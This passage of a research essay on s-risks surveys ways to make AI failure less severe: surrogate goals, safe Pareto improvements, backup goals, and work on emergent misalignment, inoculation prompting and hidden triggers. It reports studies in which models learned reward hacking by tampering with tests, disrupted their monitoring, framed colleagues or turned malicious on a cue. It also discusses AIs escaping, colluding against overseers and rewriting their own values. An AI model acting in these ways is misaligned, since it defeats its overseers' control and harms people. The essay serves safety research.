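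80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, separates the two meanings on its page *‘S-risks’*. Its staff think the future may well contain vastly more suffering than the past. But they guess that the probability of outcomes worse than human extinction is "very low", and much lower than the risk of extinction itself, partly because agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. They also point to factory farming and slavery as precedents, and say it is hard to know because fewer than 50 people work on the subject.

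A few people have tried to quantify the risk of one narrow route to disaster, in which a programming error reverses an AI's goal. This happened on a small scale at OpenAI, when a bug flipped the sign of a language model's reward and of the penalty that normally kept its text close to ordinary language. Together, the two errors left the model fluent but trained it to produce text that would get low ratings. Because the human raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text low ratings, the model soon produced only sexually explicit text.

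In the online discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant put the chance that a similar error in a far more powerful AI would cause a catastrophe at roughly 1 in 3,000, then cut that by a factor of ten after hearing objections. Another gave less than one in a million for a related case, in which an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal kills everyone before anyone notices. In this participant's experience, systems with that bug usually failed to learn. They would have given a lower figure if they did not generally distrust tiny probabilities, and they warned against acting on a number chosen that way. The first participant replied that the higher estimate had a concrete basis, because the bug had already occurred at a major AI company.

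Even the higher figure has little effect on the model unless the outcome is extraordinarily bad. If the worst future is worth −1, a 1 in 30,000 chance of it lowers V by about 0.00003. A 20% chance of losing a future worth 0.1 lowers V by 0.02, or 600 times as much.

Reversed goals are only one route to s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible* argues that s-risks could arise in many independent ways, so their combined probability is well above that of any one. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a combined chance of almost 10%. But two of the routes it names, industrial animal farming and authoritarian control, do not require an AI to escape, so they mostly lower F. Including them in B would make prevention look better than it is.

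Personal estimates may also be biased. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* cites research on optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate how likely and severe bad events are, and adds that people find it distressing to think about vast suffering. This is a reason to distrust low estimates, but it doesn't show how much to raise them. People who choose to work on s-risks may err in the other direction.

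B would be −0.5 if half of all AI failures were as bad as the best feasible future is good, or if one in twenty were ten times as bad, and in either case the rest were worth nothing. Both assumptions are much more pessimistic than the guess from 80,000 Hours. If instead 1% of failures were worth −1 and the rest nothing, B would be −0.01, and a point of prevention would be worth 0.0011, only slightly more than in the original model. Removing all the suffering after failure would be worth 0.002, or a little under two points of prevention. If that suffering counted ten times as much and F stayed at 0.1, removing it would be worth ten points of prevention.

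## Which measures only make failure less bad?

A measure that only makes failure less bad raises B, the value of the future after a failure, without changing the chance of failure. It helps once alignment or cooperation has broken down, so it can rely only on what still works at that point.

The measures researchers have worked out in most detail concern threats. An AI acting for someone may meet another AI that threatens to hurt that person unless the first AI gives in. Threats work best against what the target cares about most, so an AI that cares about people's welfare gives others a reason to threaten people. If bargaining breaks down, the threatener may carry out the threat even though both sides would have preferred a deal.

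### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that an owner gives an AI to draw threats away from what the owner values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post a year later, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of an AI that cares about preventing others from burning their own money. It works like this:

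1. Before any bargaining begins, the owner gives the AI the surrogate goal and lets other agents verify it.
2. The AI responds to a threat to burn money as it would to an equally credible threat to hurt its owner. It gives in just as often and pays just as much.
3. A threatener can now get the same concessions by threatening to burn 9 units of money as by threatening to spend 10 units on hurting the owner, so it picks the cheaper threat.
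4. If the AI refuses, the threatener burns the money, and the owner loses nothing they value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threatener demands a payment of 20 from an AI that gives in 70% of the time, and that a carried-out threat harms the owner by 100. The expected payment is 0.7 × 20 = 14, and the expected harm is 0.3 × 100 = 30. The owner then gives the AI a surrogate goal, and nine in ten threats target that goal instead of something the owner values. The AI gives in as often as before, so the expected payment stays at 14, but the expected harm to the owner falls to 0.1 × 30 = 3.

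| | Expected payment | Expected harm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Surrogate goal draws 90% of threats | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Surrogate goal draws every threat | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| No surrogate goal, and the AI always gives in | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Giving in every time would also prevent the harm, but it costs more and encourages further threats.

The threatener accepts this because it gains too. With the costs of 10 and 9 from step 3, its expected profit rises from 14 − 3 = 11 to 14 − 2.7 = 11.3. It needs a bigger discount if it doubts that the AI would give in to surrogate threats as often. If it suspects that the AI would do so only 65% of the time, threatening to burn 9 would earn it just 13 − 3.15 = 9.85, and it would go back to threatening the owner. It would switch only if the AI took a threat to burn about 5.7 as seriously as the original one. DiGiovanni's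 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* allows for such a discount to compensate the threatener for its risk.

The surrogate goal therefore has to be about the right strength. If the AI cares too little about burned money, threateners will go back to targeting the owner, and if it cares too much, it will hand over more than it would have without the surrogate goal.

A surrogate goal helps when bargaining fails only if the AI really holds it and the threatener believes that it does. The threatener must also want the concession more than the harm, so a surrogate goal gives no protection against an AI that hurts people out of spite. It also doesn't help with Gloor's near misses or with suffering as a side effect, because in those cases nobody is trying to extract a concession.

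Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make agents based on language models meet the first of these conditions, by getting them to react to threats of burning money just as they react to ordinary threats. They compared four methods that used prompting, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and scaffolding (program code that organises the model's work). Scaffolding did best, and fine-tuning also beat simple prompting. This result is encouraging for an AI that is still under its owner's control and faces threats from one that isn't. But an AI that has itself escaped may be able to discard the code around it, so scaffolding may be the wrong place for a surrogate goal that has to survive an escape.

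### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one way to make a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the formal theory with an example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back. If both send armies to demand it, they fight a devastating war. Either country could do without an army, but it would do very badly against an armed one, so by default both commissions will arm.

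The countries can instead order their commissions to stay unarmed and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. They could enforce this by paying the commissions according to the scores in the third column.

| Choice | Armed: value to the two countries | Unarmed: score for the two commissions | Unarmed: value to the two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
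| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same scores with or without armies, so they should make the same choices. If both would have demanded the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. The outcome is the same as before in every other case.

An ordinary peace deal would be harder to reach. If each country expects the other to back down, each expects to get 2, and neither will accept a deal worth 1. Both can accept the SPI without giving up that expectation. They also don't need to estimate the chance of war, because the SPI leaves them no worse off even if that chance is zero. If each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4, as in the game's only symmetric equilibrium, the chance of war is 1 in 16, and the SPI raises each country's average payoff from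 0.75 to 1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions for this. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their play. The second is that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, a new game is an SPI on an old one exactly when every outcome that could have occurred in the old game corresponds to outcomes in the new game that are at least as good for everyone.

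Each country also needs a reason not to cheat by sending its army. The instructions therefore apply only if the other country issues matching ones, and otherwise the commission sends its army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can sustain any SPI as an equilibrium with such conditional instructions, provided that default play gives each player at least what it could secure against the most hostile opponent. Each side must be able to see the other's instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers SPIs based on commitments that others can verify only after the fact.

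The second assumption is easier to doubt. People often settle on an option because of its name or history, which the payoffs don't include. A commission that knows no soldiers will die may also not treat a penalty that exists only on paper as if it were a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a model should include context where it matters, but then the two games may no longer have the same structure.

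The desert example also depends on having harmless options that nobody would use by default. The game of Chicken, where two drivers race toward each other and each can dare or swerve, may have no such options. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses payments instead. In its version, a crash costs each player 9, and every other outcome is worth 6 to the two players together. The players first play a symbolic round on paper. If both dare on paper, they choose a safe outcome in reality and pay an outsider 6 − (−18) = 24, which leaves them as badly off as a crash would have.

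They sell the right to this payment in advance. An outsider who thinks each player will dare one time in six would pay up to 24/36, or two thirds of a unit, and the players split the price. Their reasons to dare or swerve stay the same, because they receive the price whatever happens. What they lose in a crash goes to the outsider instead of being destroyed. This works in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary, but it requires an outsider who can pay, collect and stay out of the game, and there may be no such party after an AI takeover.

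Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made SPIs much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which SPI to use, since they could fight over how to share the gains. Random payoffs are weak evidence about the conflicts that real AI systems will face, so the experiment is better evidence of how widely the methods apply relative to each other than of how often they would prevent a disaster.

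### When agents would agree to one

Even if an SPI would leave everyone better off, an agent may refuse to join. It may fear that the other side will demand more once it knows that conflict has become less harmful, or that an opponent who stays out will bargain harder against those who join. The two sides may also insist on different SPIs, which recreates the original dispute.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a type of SPI called renegotiation, in which each agent keeps its original demand but adds a fallback in case the demands clash. DiGiovanni gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation they make the same demands, but after a clash both attempt a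 takeover without using doomsday devices. The resulting fight may still be terrible, but it is less bad than if a doomsday device were used.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents will prefer to take part under certain conditions:

- **Steady demands.** Each agent makes the same demands whether or not the other takes part.
- **No expected punishment.** Agents don't expect opponents who stay out to bargain harder against those who take part. The argument for this is that an agent can offer its fallback only to opponents who don't do so, and bargaining harder would then forfeit the fallback.
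- **Independent choices.** Agents commit to their strategies without influencing one another's choice.
- **Checkable hypotheticals.** Each agent can verify how the other's strategy would have responded to commitments that nobody actually made.

To settle which SPI to use, each agent offers a set of fallbacks. None of these is better for the opponent than getting everything it demanded, so the opponent has no incentive to provoke a clash. As a result, no agent does worse than if it had fully conceded. In the example, this would guarantee the first agent the equivalent of a 20% share and the second the equivalent of 50%.

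The last condition is especially demanding because reading the other side's promise isn't enough to meet it. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid it, since an opponent could just verify that the owner had changed the AI's goals and handed over the bargaining. DiGiovanni also says that the independence condition may be unnecessary, and that one of the 2024 algorithms needs reworking because its unconditional offer of a fallback invites exploitation.

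### Would capable AIs do this anyway?

If SPIs benefit everyone, AIs capable enough to cause a catastrophe might work them out and use them without help. DiGiovanni agrees that this is likely. In the earlier example, a surrogate goal that drew 90% of threats reduced expected harm by 27 units. If AIs would adopt such a goal without help in 90% of cases, work done today could reduce expected harm by at most 2.7 units.

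But people or early AIs might rule SPIs out before anyone capable can use them. For example, two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can see what the other has done, and discover too late that their demands add up to 120%. A promise to back down if the demands clash may not help, because an opponent who knows about it can safely demand more.

*The Commitment Races problem* compares this to both drivers in Chicken throwing out their steering wheels at once. It also describes two AIs that modify themselves to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes an agent that may refuse for a time to learn about its opponent's commitments, to show that early demands cannot influence it, and the opponent may do the same.

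Safety rules could also lock an AI out of adopting a surrogate goal. To prevent misalignment, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. The added risk depends on how well the exception is drafted, since an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons could use it as an excuse.

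DiGiovanni's April 2026 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on these risks. The center plans to study when agents would choose SPIs, persuade AI companies to keep the option open where that requires little of them, and prepare AI systems to take over some of the research. It has also started to test whether current models make commitments that rule SPIs out. It plans to test whether models endorse such commitments, fail to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable, or reject one because they misunderstand the other side's incentives.

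By the summer, the institute had posted a brief report on its first tests, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026). The update gives no failure rates and says that having a very small staff has limited progress on the agenda. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out next steps and a rough standard for which mistakes are unambiguous. The agenda warns that clear mistakes may show up in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and that results from current models may not carry over to later ones. So the case for early work still rests mainly on the argument about lock-out.

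### Backup goals and dummy goals

Gloor's suggested backup goal for near misses would replace a faulty main goal with a simpler one that has less to do with minds. Whether the backup should aim for an empty future is a separate ethical question.

For a backup to work, something must detect the fault, the switch must still operate, and the backup goal must be sound. If each had an independent 70% chance of working, the backup would help in about a third of failures. But the chances are probably not independent. In the OpenAI accident, one bug reversed both the reward and the penalty. If a backup goal shared code with the main goal, one bug could similarly break both.

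Detecting the error may be the hardest part. An AI that judges its goals by those goals will find nothing wrong with them, so the warning has to come from outside the AI or from a check it has no reason to disable. A backup is most plausible for an error that its designers can describe in advance, such as a reversed sign, and least plausible for a subtle misunderstanding of human welfare, the kind of near miss that would be hardest to notice.

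A dummy goal limits the harm from failure at an earlier stage, while the system is still being tested. Developers first train and test a powerful system on a placeholder goal that has nothing to do with people, and give it the intended values only after it passes their safety tests. If it escapes during testing, it pursues the placeholder goal. It might still kill everyone, but it would have less reason to create minds and mistake what is good for them.

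That protection ends when the developers install the real goal, and it works only if the AI has actually learned the placeholder goal. Language models complicate this, because they learn a great deal about people from human writing before anyone trains them toward a particular goal. A more modest placeholder could also cause more suffering, by Gloor's reasoning about paperclips. And a system that behaves well with the placeholder may behave differently with the real goal, so the developers would have to repeat at least some of their tests.

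### Shaping an AI that nobody controls

Developers could also try to influence what an AI would be like if it escaped. Even if they fail to make it obedient or give it the right values, they might still make it free of spite or careful about irreversible commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how personality traits learned in training carry over to new situations, and recently decided to focus on malevolent personas. An escaped AI with no desire to be cruel could still cause suffering as a side effect, but it would not seek it out.

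This only helps if some of the training survives the failure of the rest. Certain traits might survive. An AI that wants paperclips may want to drop a rule against causing suffering, but it has no obvious incentive to become spiteful, and it would benefit from avoiding a ruinous war. DiGiovanni similarly argues that a misaligned AI has no clear reason to sabotage research on SPIs, since they are meant to benefit all parties. This is an advantage over measures that an escaped AI would want to remove. But it doesn't help if the training never produced the trait, or if the same fault that let the AI escape also made it malevolent.

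Some of this work also makes failure less likely, since a malevolent AI may be more inclined to rebel. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), another borderline case, proposes training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, so that they would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. An AI that valued money by its square root would score the first option at about 6.3 and the second at 5. A misaligned AI with such preferences might accept a modest payment instead of gambling on a rebellion, which would prevent the failure, provided the AI trusted people to pay. The same preferences could make failure less bad only if the AI rebelled anyway, by making it less willing to risk a war with other AIs.

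### Responding to a disaster

Society can also prepare to limit the damage from an AI disaster, though these preparations do nothing to stop one from starting. It could plan how to disconnect data centres and infected networks, keep copies of essential software offline, and make sure that hospitals, power stations and food suppliers can operate without the systems that have failed.

Response measures require people who are alive, able to communicate and still in control of enough equipment to act. A disaster plan that depends on the same networks or AI assistants as everything else may fail along with them. Response is therefore most useful against an AI that does great damage but either cannot defeat organised opposition or does not try to.

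Speed also matters. If people shut down an escaped system within hours, they may regain control before it shapes the future at all, and their preparations will have prevented the failure. If they only keep some cities supplied while the AI spreads elsewhere, they make the failure less bad for the people in those cities but do nothing for any minds the AI later creates.

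## Which measures make failure both less likely and less bad?

Some measures make AI failure both less likely and less severe. Good brakes, for example, prevent some car collisions and reduce the speed of others. Economists call this self-insurance-cum-protection, a term Kangoh Lee used in *Risk Aversion and Self-Insurance-cum-Protection* (1998).

The two effects multiply. A measure that cuts both the probability p and the severity D by 20% leaves 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the expected loss, a reduction of 36%. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of losing 100 units becomes an 8% chance of losing 80, and the expected loss falls from 10 to 6.4. A dual-purpose measure can therefore be worth buying even if other measures cut p or D by more. If the same money could cut p by 3%, D by 3% or both by 2%, cutting both would lower the expected loss by almost 4%, compared with 3% for either of the others.

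But such a measure can fail at both jobs at once. Suppose it has an even chance of cutting both the probability and the severity of failure by 40%, and otherwise does nothing. On average, it leaves 68% of the expected loss. Two separate measures, one for each factor, would leave 64% if each had an independent even chance of achieving the same 40% cut. This is a simple example of the shared weaknesses that Dung and Mai warn about.

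A measure's effect also depends on what replaces the failure it removes. Suppose the 10% chance of failure consists of a 2% chance of a malicious AI that does 300 units of harm and an 8% chance of an indifferent one that does 50. Research that halves the chance of a malicious AI could have either of two results.

| | Chance of failure | Average severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research on malice | 10% | 100 | 10 |
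| Half of the would-be malicious AIs turn out safe | 9% | 77.8 | 7 |
| Half of them turn out indifferent and escape anyway | 10% | 75 | 7.5 |

Most of the gain comes from lower severity in both cases. The research lowers both factors only if an AI without malice is also less likely to escape.

### Malicious personas

Research on personas, the characters that a language model can take on, is the leading candidate for a measure that makes failure both less likely and less bad. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to such a broad range of harmful behavior, the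 result is called emergent misalignment. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same flawed code when users had requested it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and scored its replies to 44 unrelated questions. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones. One model trained on bad car advice responded to a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found the effect in a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, which gave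 aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterward.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They found a pattern of activity that responds most strongly to text by morally questionable characters, and named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. A plausible explanation is that the model has learned many characters from human writing and that playing a villain is an easy way to fit the bad examples, which would lead it to act like a villain in other ways too.

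Few developers would deliberately train a model on bad advice. A more likely route to misalignment is reward hacking, in which a model games the training signal to get a high score, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. The evidence that reward hacking has this effect is mixed. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat in the company's own training environments. But when Wang and colleagues tested two OpenAI models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, though they became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks than comparison models that hadn't learned to cheat.

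In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models to repeat Anthropic's experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. Some models learned about the cheats from their prompts, and others from about 70,000 synthetic documents. All four models learned to cheat when given the prompts, but only the two OLMo models did so with the documents alone. These two gave misaligned responses in about 6 to 13% of cases, averaged over six tests. The controls were trained the same way with the cheats disabled, but the worst model's control also drifted towards misalignment, which makes the effect of cheating less clear. When the researchers combined documents and prompts, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, became significantly less misaligned.

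Two of the six tests correspond roughly to the two factors in the expected loss, the likelihood of failure and its severity. A model that disrupts its monitoring is more likely to escape, and a model that frames a colleague is willing to hurt someone. The worst OLMo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but disrupted monitoring in only 4%. Another version did each in 15% of trials. A training change that makes a model less cruel may therefore do little to make it easier to control, so researchers have to measure both factors to know whether they have lowered both.

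### Inoculation prompting

Developers can't always fix this by removing the bad examples, because they can't always find them and some don't look bad. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 by training it to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Inoculation prompting leaves the examples in place and changes the instructions around them:

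1. Developers add a line to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour.
2. They train the model on the original answers.
3. They leave the line out when people use the model.

The added line makes the bad answers unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. In a simple demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish while instructing it to speak Spanish. After training, the model answered in English when the instruction was absent, but still often used capitals.

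A single line telling GPT-4.1 that it was a malicious, evil assistant removed almost all the emergent misalignment caused by training data on insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes. The models kept their narrow habits, so one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. In the insecure-code case, a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one but didn't mention the flaws in the code had no protective effect.

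Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the same technique independently and tried it on four other problems. In one, every example solution cheated on a coding test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the small model Qwen 2 7B solved more problems honestly than before training, because it still learned proper syntax and how to follow instructions. Wording mattered a great deal; for example, telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct prevented flattery much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested.

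Part of this success may come simply from starting every training example with the same sentence. A model may tie everything it learns to that sentence and show less of it once the sentence is gone. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, using seven set-ups based on the two original papers. In the insecure-code set-up, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, and replacing the fixed inoculation prompt with many paraphrases removed its benefit. In the reward-hacking set-up, paraphrasing removed most of the benefit. Some prompts also instructed the model to do exactly what the data showed, which left it little to learn from either the good or the bad parts.

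These tests used fairly weak models and one training run per data point, and paraphrasing may weaken real inoculation as well as the confound. Riché and Warncke still think the technique mainly works as intended when it works well, but they couldn't determine how much of the effect is real. Somewhat reassuringly, a later paper, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), used 64 paraphrases with a 120-billion-parameter model and still found that inoculation prompting greatly reduced misalignment.

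### Hidden triggers and inoculation adapters

A more worrying possibility is that the malice remains in the model and appears only when cued. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested several remedies with prompts that resembled the training data. The last row of the table below is for GPT-4.1 trained with an inoculation prompt on answers that fit Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, 11% of the model's answers were misaligned.

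| Model and training | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% are poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% | A question about a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good answers | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | A request to format the answer as code |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% | Classroom wording |
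| GPT-4.1, Hitler's biography, inoculated | 6% | 13% | The inoculation prompt |

The cue can look harmless. After inoculated training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when a prompt merely described it as truthful. Further training doesn't always remove the problem. Wang and colleagues had brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with 35 short steps of training on good examples. But when Dubiński and colleagues used as many as 10,000 good examples, the coding cue still produced misaligned answers 0.4% of the time, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

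Hidden triggers are a particular problem for softening, because an AI that has escaped will meet many situations that its developers never tested. If one of those situations contains a trigger, the malice could return after the failure, when nobody can retrain the system. Inoculation could then make failure less likely during ordinary use without making it much less severe.

When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's, the misalignment brought back by the exact inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when the internal activity they produce is closer to that produced by the inoculation prompt, which offers a way to look for triggers.

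In *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of additional weights. They first train this adapter to produce only the bad behaviour. They then attach it to the model and freeze it while a second adapter learns the real task from mixed data. Because the frozen adapter already produces the bad behaviour, training pushes the second adapter less towards learning it. After training, they remove the first adapter and keep the second.

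Across nine set-ups, this method suppressed bad traits more strongly on average than inoculation prompting, and the researchers detected no new hidden triggers from the basic version. The margin is uncertain because results varied widely between set-ups and the researchers had designed three of the nine to be hard for inoculation prompting. The adapters also suppressed some good traits. Nobody had yet studied them in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training in which reward hacking arises.

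### From bad answers to catastrophes

The Center on Long-Term Risk does this work because it believes malicious personas are an alignment failure of special concern for s-risks, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). The review doesn't argue for this belief at length, but there is a simple case for it. A malicious AI would seek out suffering instead of causing it as a side effect, so the more powerful it became, the more suffering it could create. Surrogate goals would also not protect against such an AI.

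The case that malice makes failure more likely is weaker. A malicious AI has a motive to escape, but so does an indifferent one such as Gloor's paperclip maximiser. If most dangerous systems would be indifferent, removing malice would make the worst cases much less severe but barely change the probability of failure.

The experiments can't show how large either effect would be. They measure how often a model gives a bad answer, not the probability that an AI escapes or the harm it would do afterwards. Many of the bad answers came from a persona resembling a comic villain, which was replying to a single question and had no plan or means of carrying one out. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a system that could defeat its developers would have gone through much more training. That training might remove the persona, make it permanent, or teach it to pass tests.

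A measure that works on one size of model may not work on another. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prepare models for inoculation at an earlier stage of training, by teaching them that bad behaviour belongs to a special context marked by an invented word. This lowered broad misalignment by about 20 percentage points on average in their 120-billion-parameter model, but the result did not carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. The training settings may explain this, but developers of a much larger system would have little opportunity to find the right settings by trial and error.

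The experiments show that ordinary training mistakes can produce malice, and that easy changes can reduce how much of it appears. Anthropic has already used one of these changes, inoculation prompting, in training its own models. Adding a line to training prompts takes so little effort that even a small percentage cut in severity could justify it. Relying on it as the only protection against a malicious AI would be much harder to justify.

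### Spite and conflict between AIs

Spite is a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm someone else. The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated whether AIs learn it from constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

The worry can be illustrated mathematically with a game in which two players always divide 10 points. A player's lead over its opponent is its own score minus the opponent's, which equals twice its own score minus 10. Whatever raises its score also raises its lead, so training in this game rewards the same behavior whether an AI wants points or wants to be ahead. The difference appears in other games. If an AI can choose either 5 points for each player or 4 points for itself and none for its opponent, it will take the first option if it wants points and the second if it wants to be ahead.

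This shows how training could allow spite, but not that AIs trained this way become spiteful. The center had not published its results when it wrote the 2025 review, and its publication list for the first half of 2026 contains no paper on the experiment.

Less spite would make a failure less bad and could also prevent some failures. Suppose that seizing control would gain an AI 10 units of what it wants, with an expected loss of 12. An AI that cares only about those units wouldn't do it, but one that also values the harm to humans at 5 units would. Removing the spite prevents this takeover. It wouldn't prevent one that gained the AI 20 units, because that would be worthwhile to the AI even without spite.

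Research on conflict is harder to classify. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* calls conflict a major risk factor for s-risks. It also notes that AIs in long exchanges could lead one another into situations far from those their safety training covered. Finding and correcting that drift would help prevent failures, as would keeping AIs that act for rival owners from starting a fight that neither owner can stop. But AIs that cooperate well with each other might also find it easier to combine against the people overseeing them. Research that makes AIs less spiteful towards everyone is therefore more likely to serve both aims than research that only makes them better at reaching agreements with one another.

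### Slower, tested development

Slowing down AI development gives people time to find problems in one system before it helps build the next. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Five such waits would add 300 to 450 days.

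The time makes failure less likely if testers use it well, because they may find a fault that the successor would otherwise inherit, and developers can then fix it or stop. Ordinary tests may not be enough, since the models that Dubiński and colleagues studied looked safe until a prompt contained the right cue. Looking inside the model may help. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test.

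Waiting lowers the severity of a failure if testers also look for malice and spite, or if governments and companies use the time to prepare for a disaster. Waiting alone doesn't, and checking only whether a model would escape helps only with prevention. Moving in smaller steps might also mean that the first serious failure involves a weaker system, which could do less damage, but safety measures that only postpone a failure could mean that it involves a stronger one.

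The effect of a delay depends on who has to wait. In the earlier example, a careful developer had a 2% chance of failure and a careless one had an 18% chance, making the overall chance 10%. If both wait and this halves their risks, the overall chance falls to 5%. If only the careful developer waits, and this lowers its risk to 1% but also lowers its chance of finishing first from 50% to 40%, the overall chance rises to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 18% = 11.2%. The average failure could also become worse, because more of the failures would come from the careless developer, which is less likely to have checked its system for malice.

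## Can preventing failures make the remaining ones worse?

A safety measure that only postpones a failure may make it more severe, because the AI may be more powerful by the time it fails. A measure could also make failures worse by bringing an AI's goals close to human values without getting them right.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. A bystander who knows all this should refuse, because she will break a few bones if she falls without the chalk but may die if it helps her climb higher first.

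The AI version has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. The paper suggests counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

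Together these premises imply that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They say the argument does not apply to most ordinary precautions, since sterilising a scalpel does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

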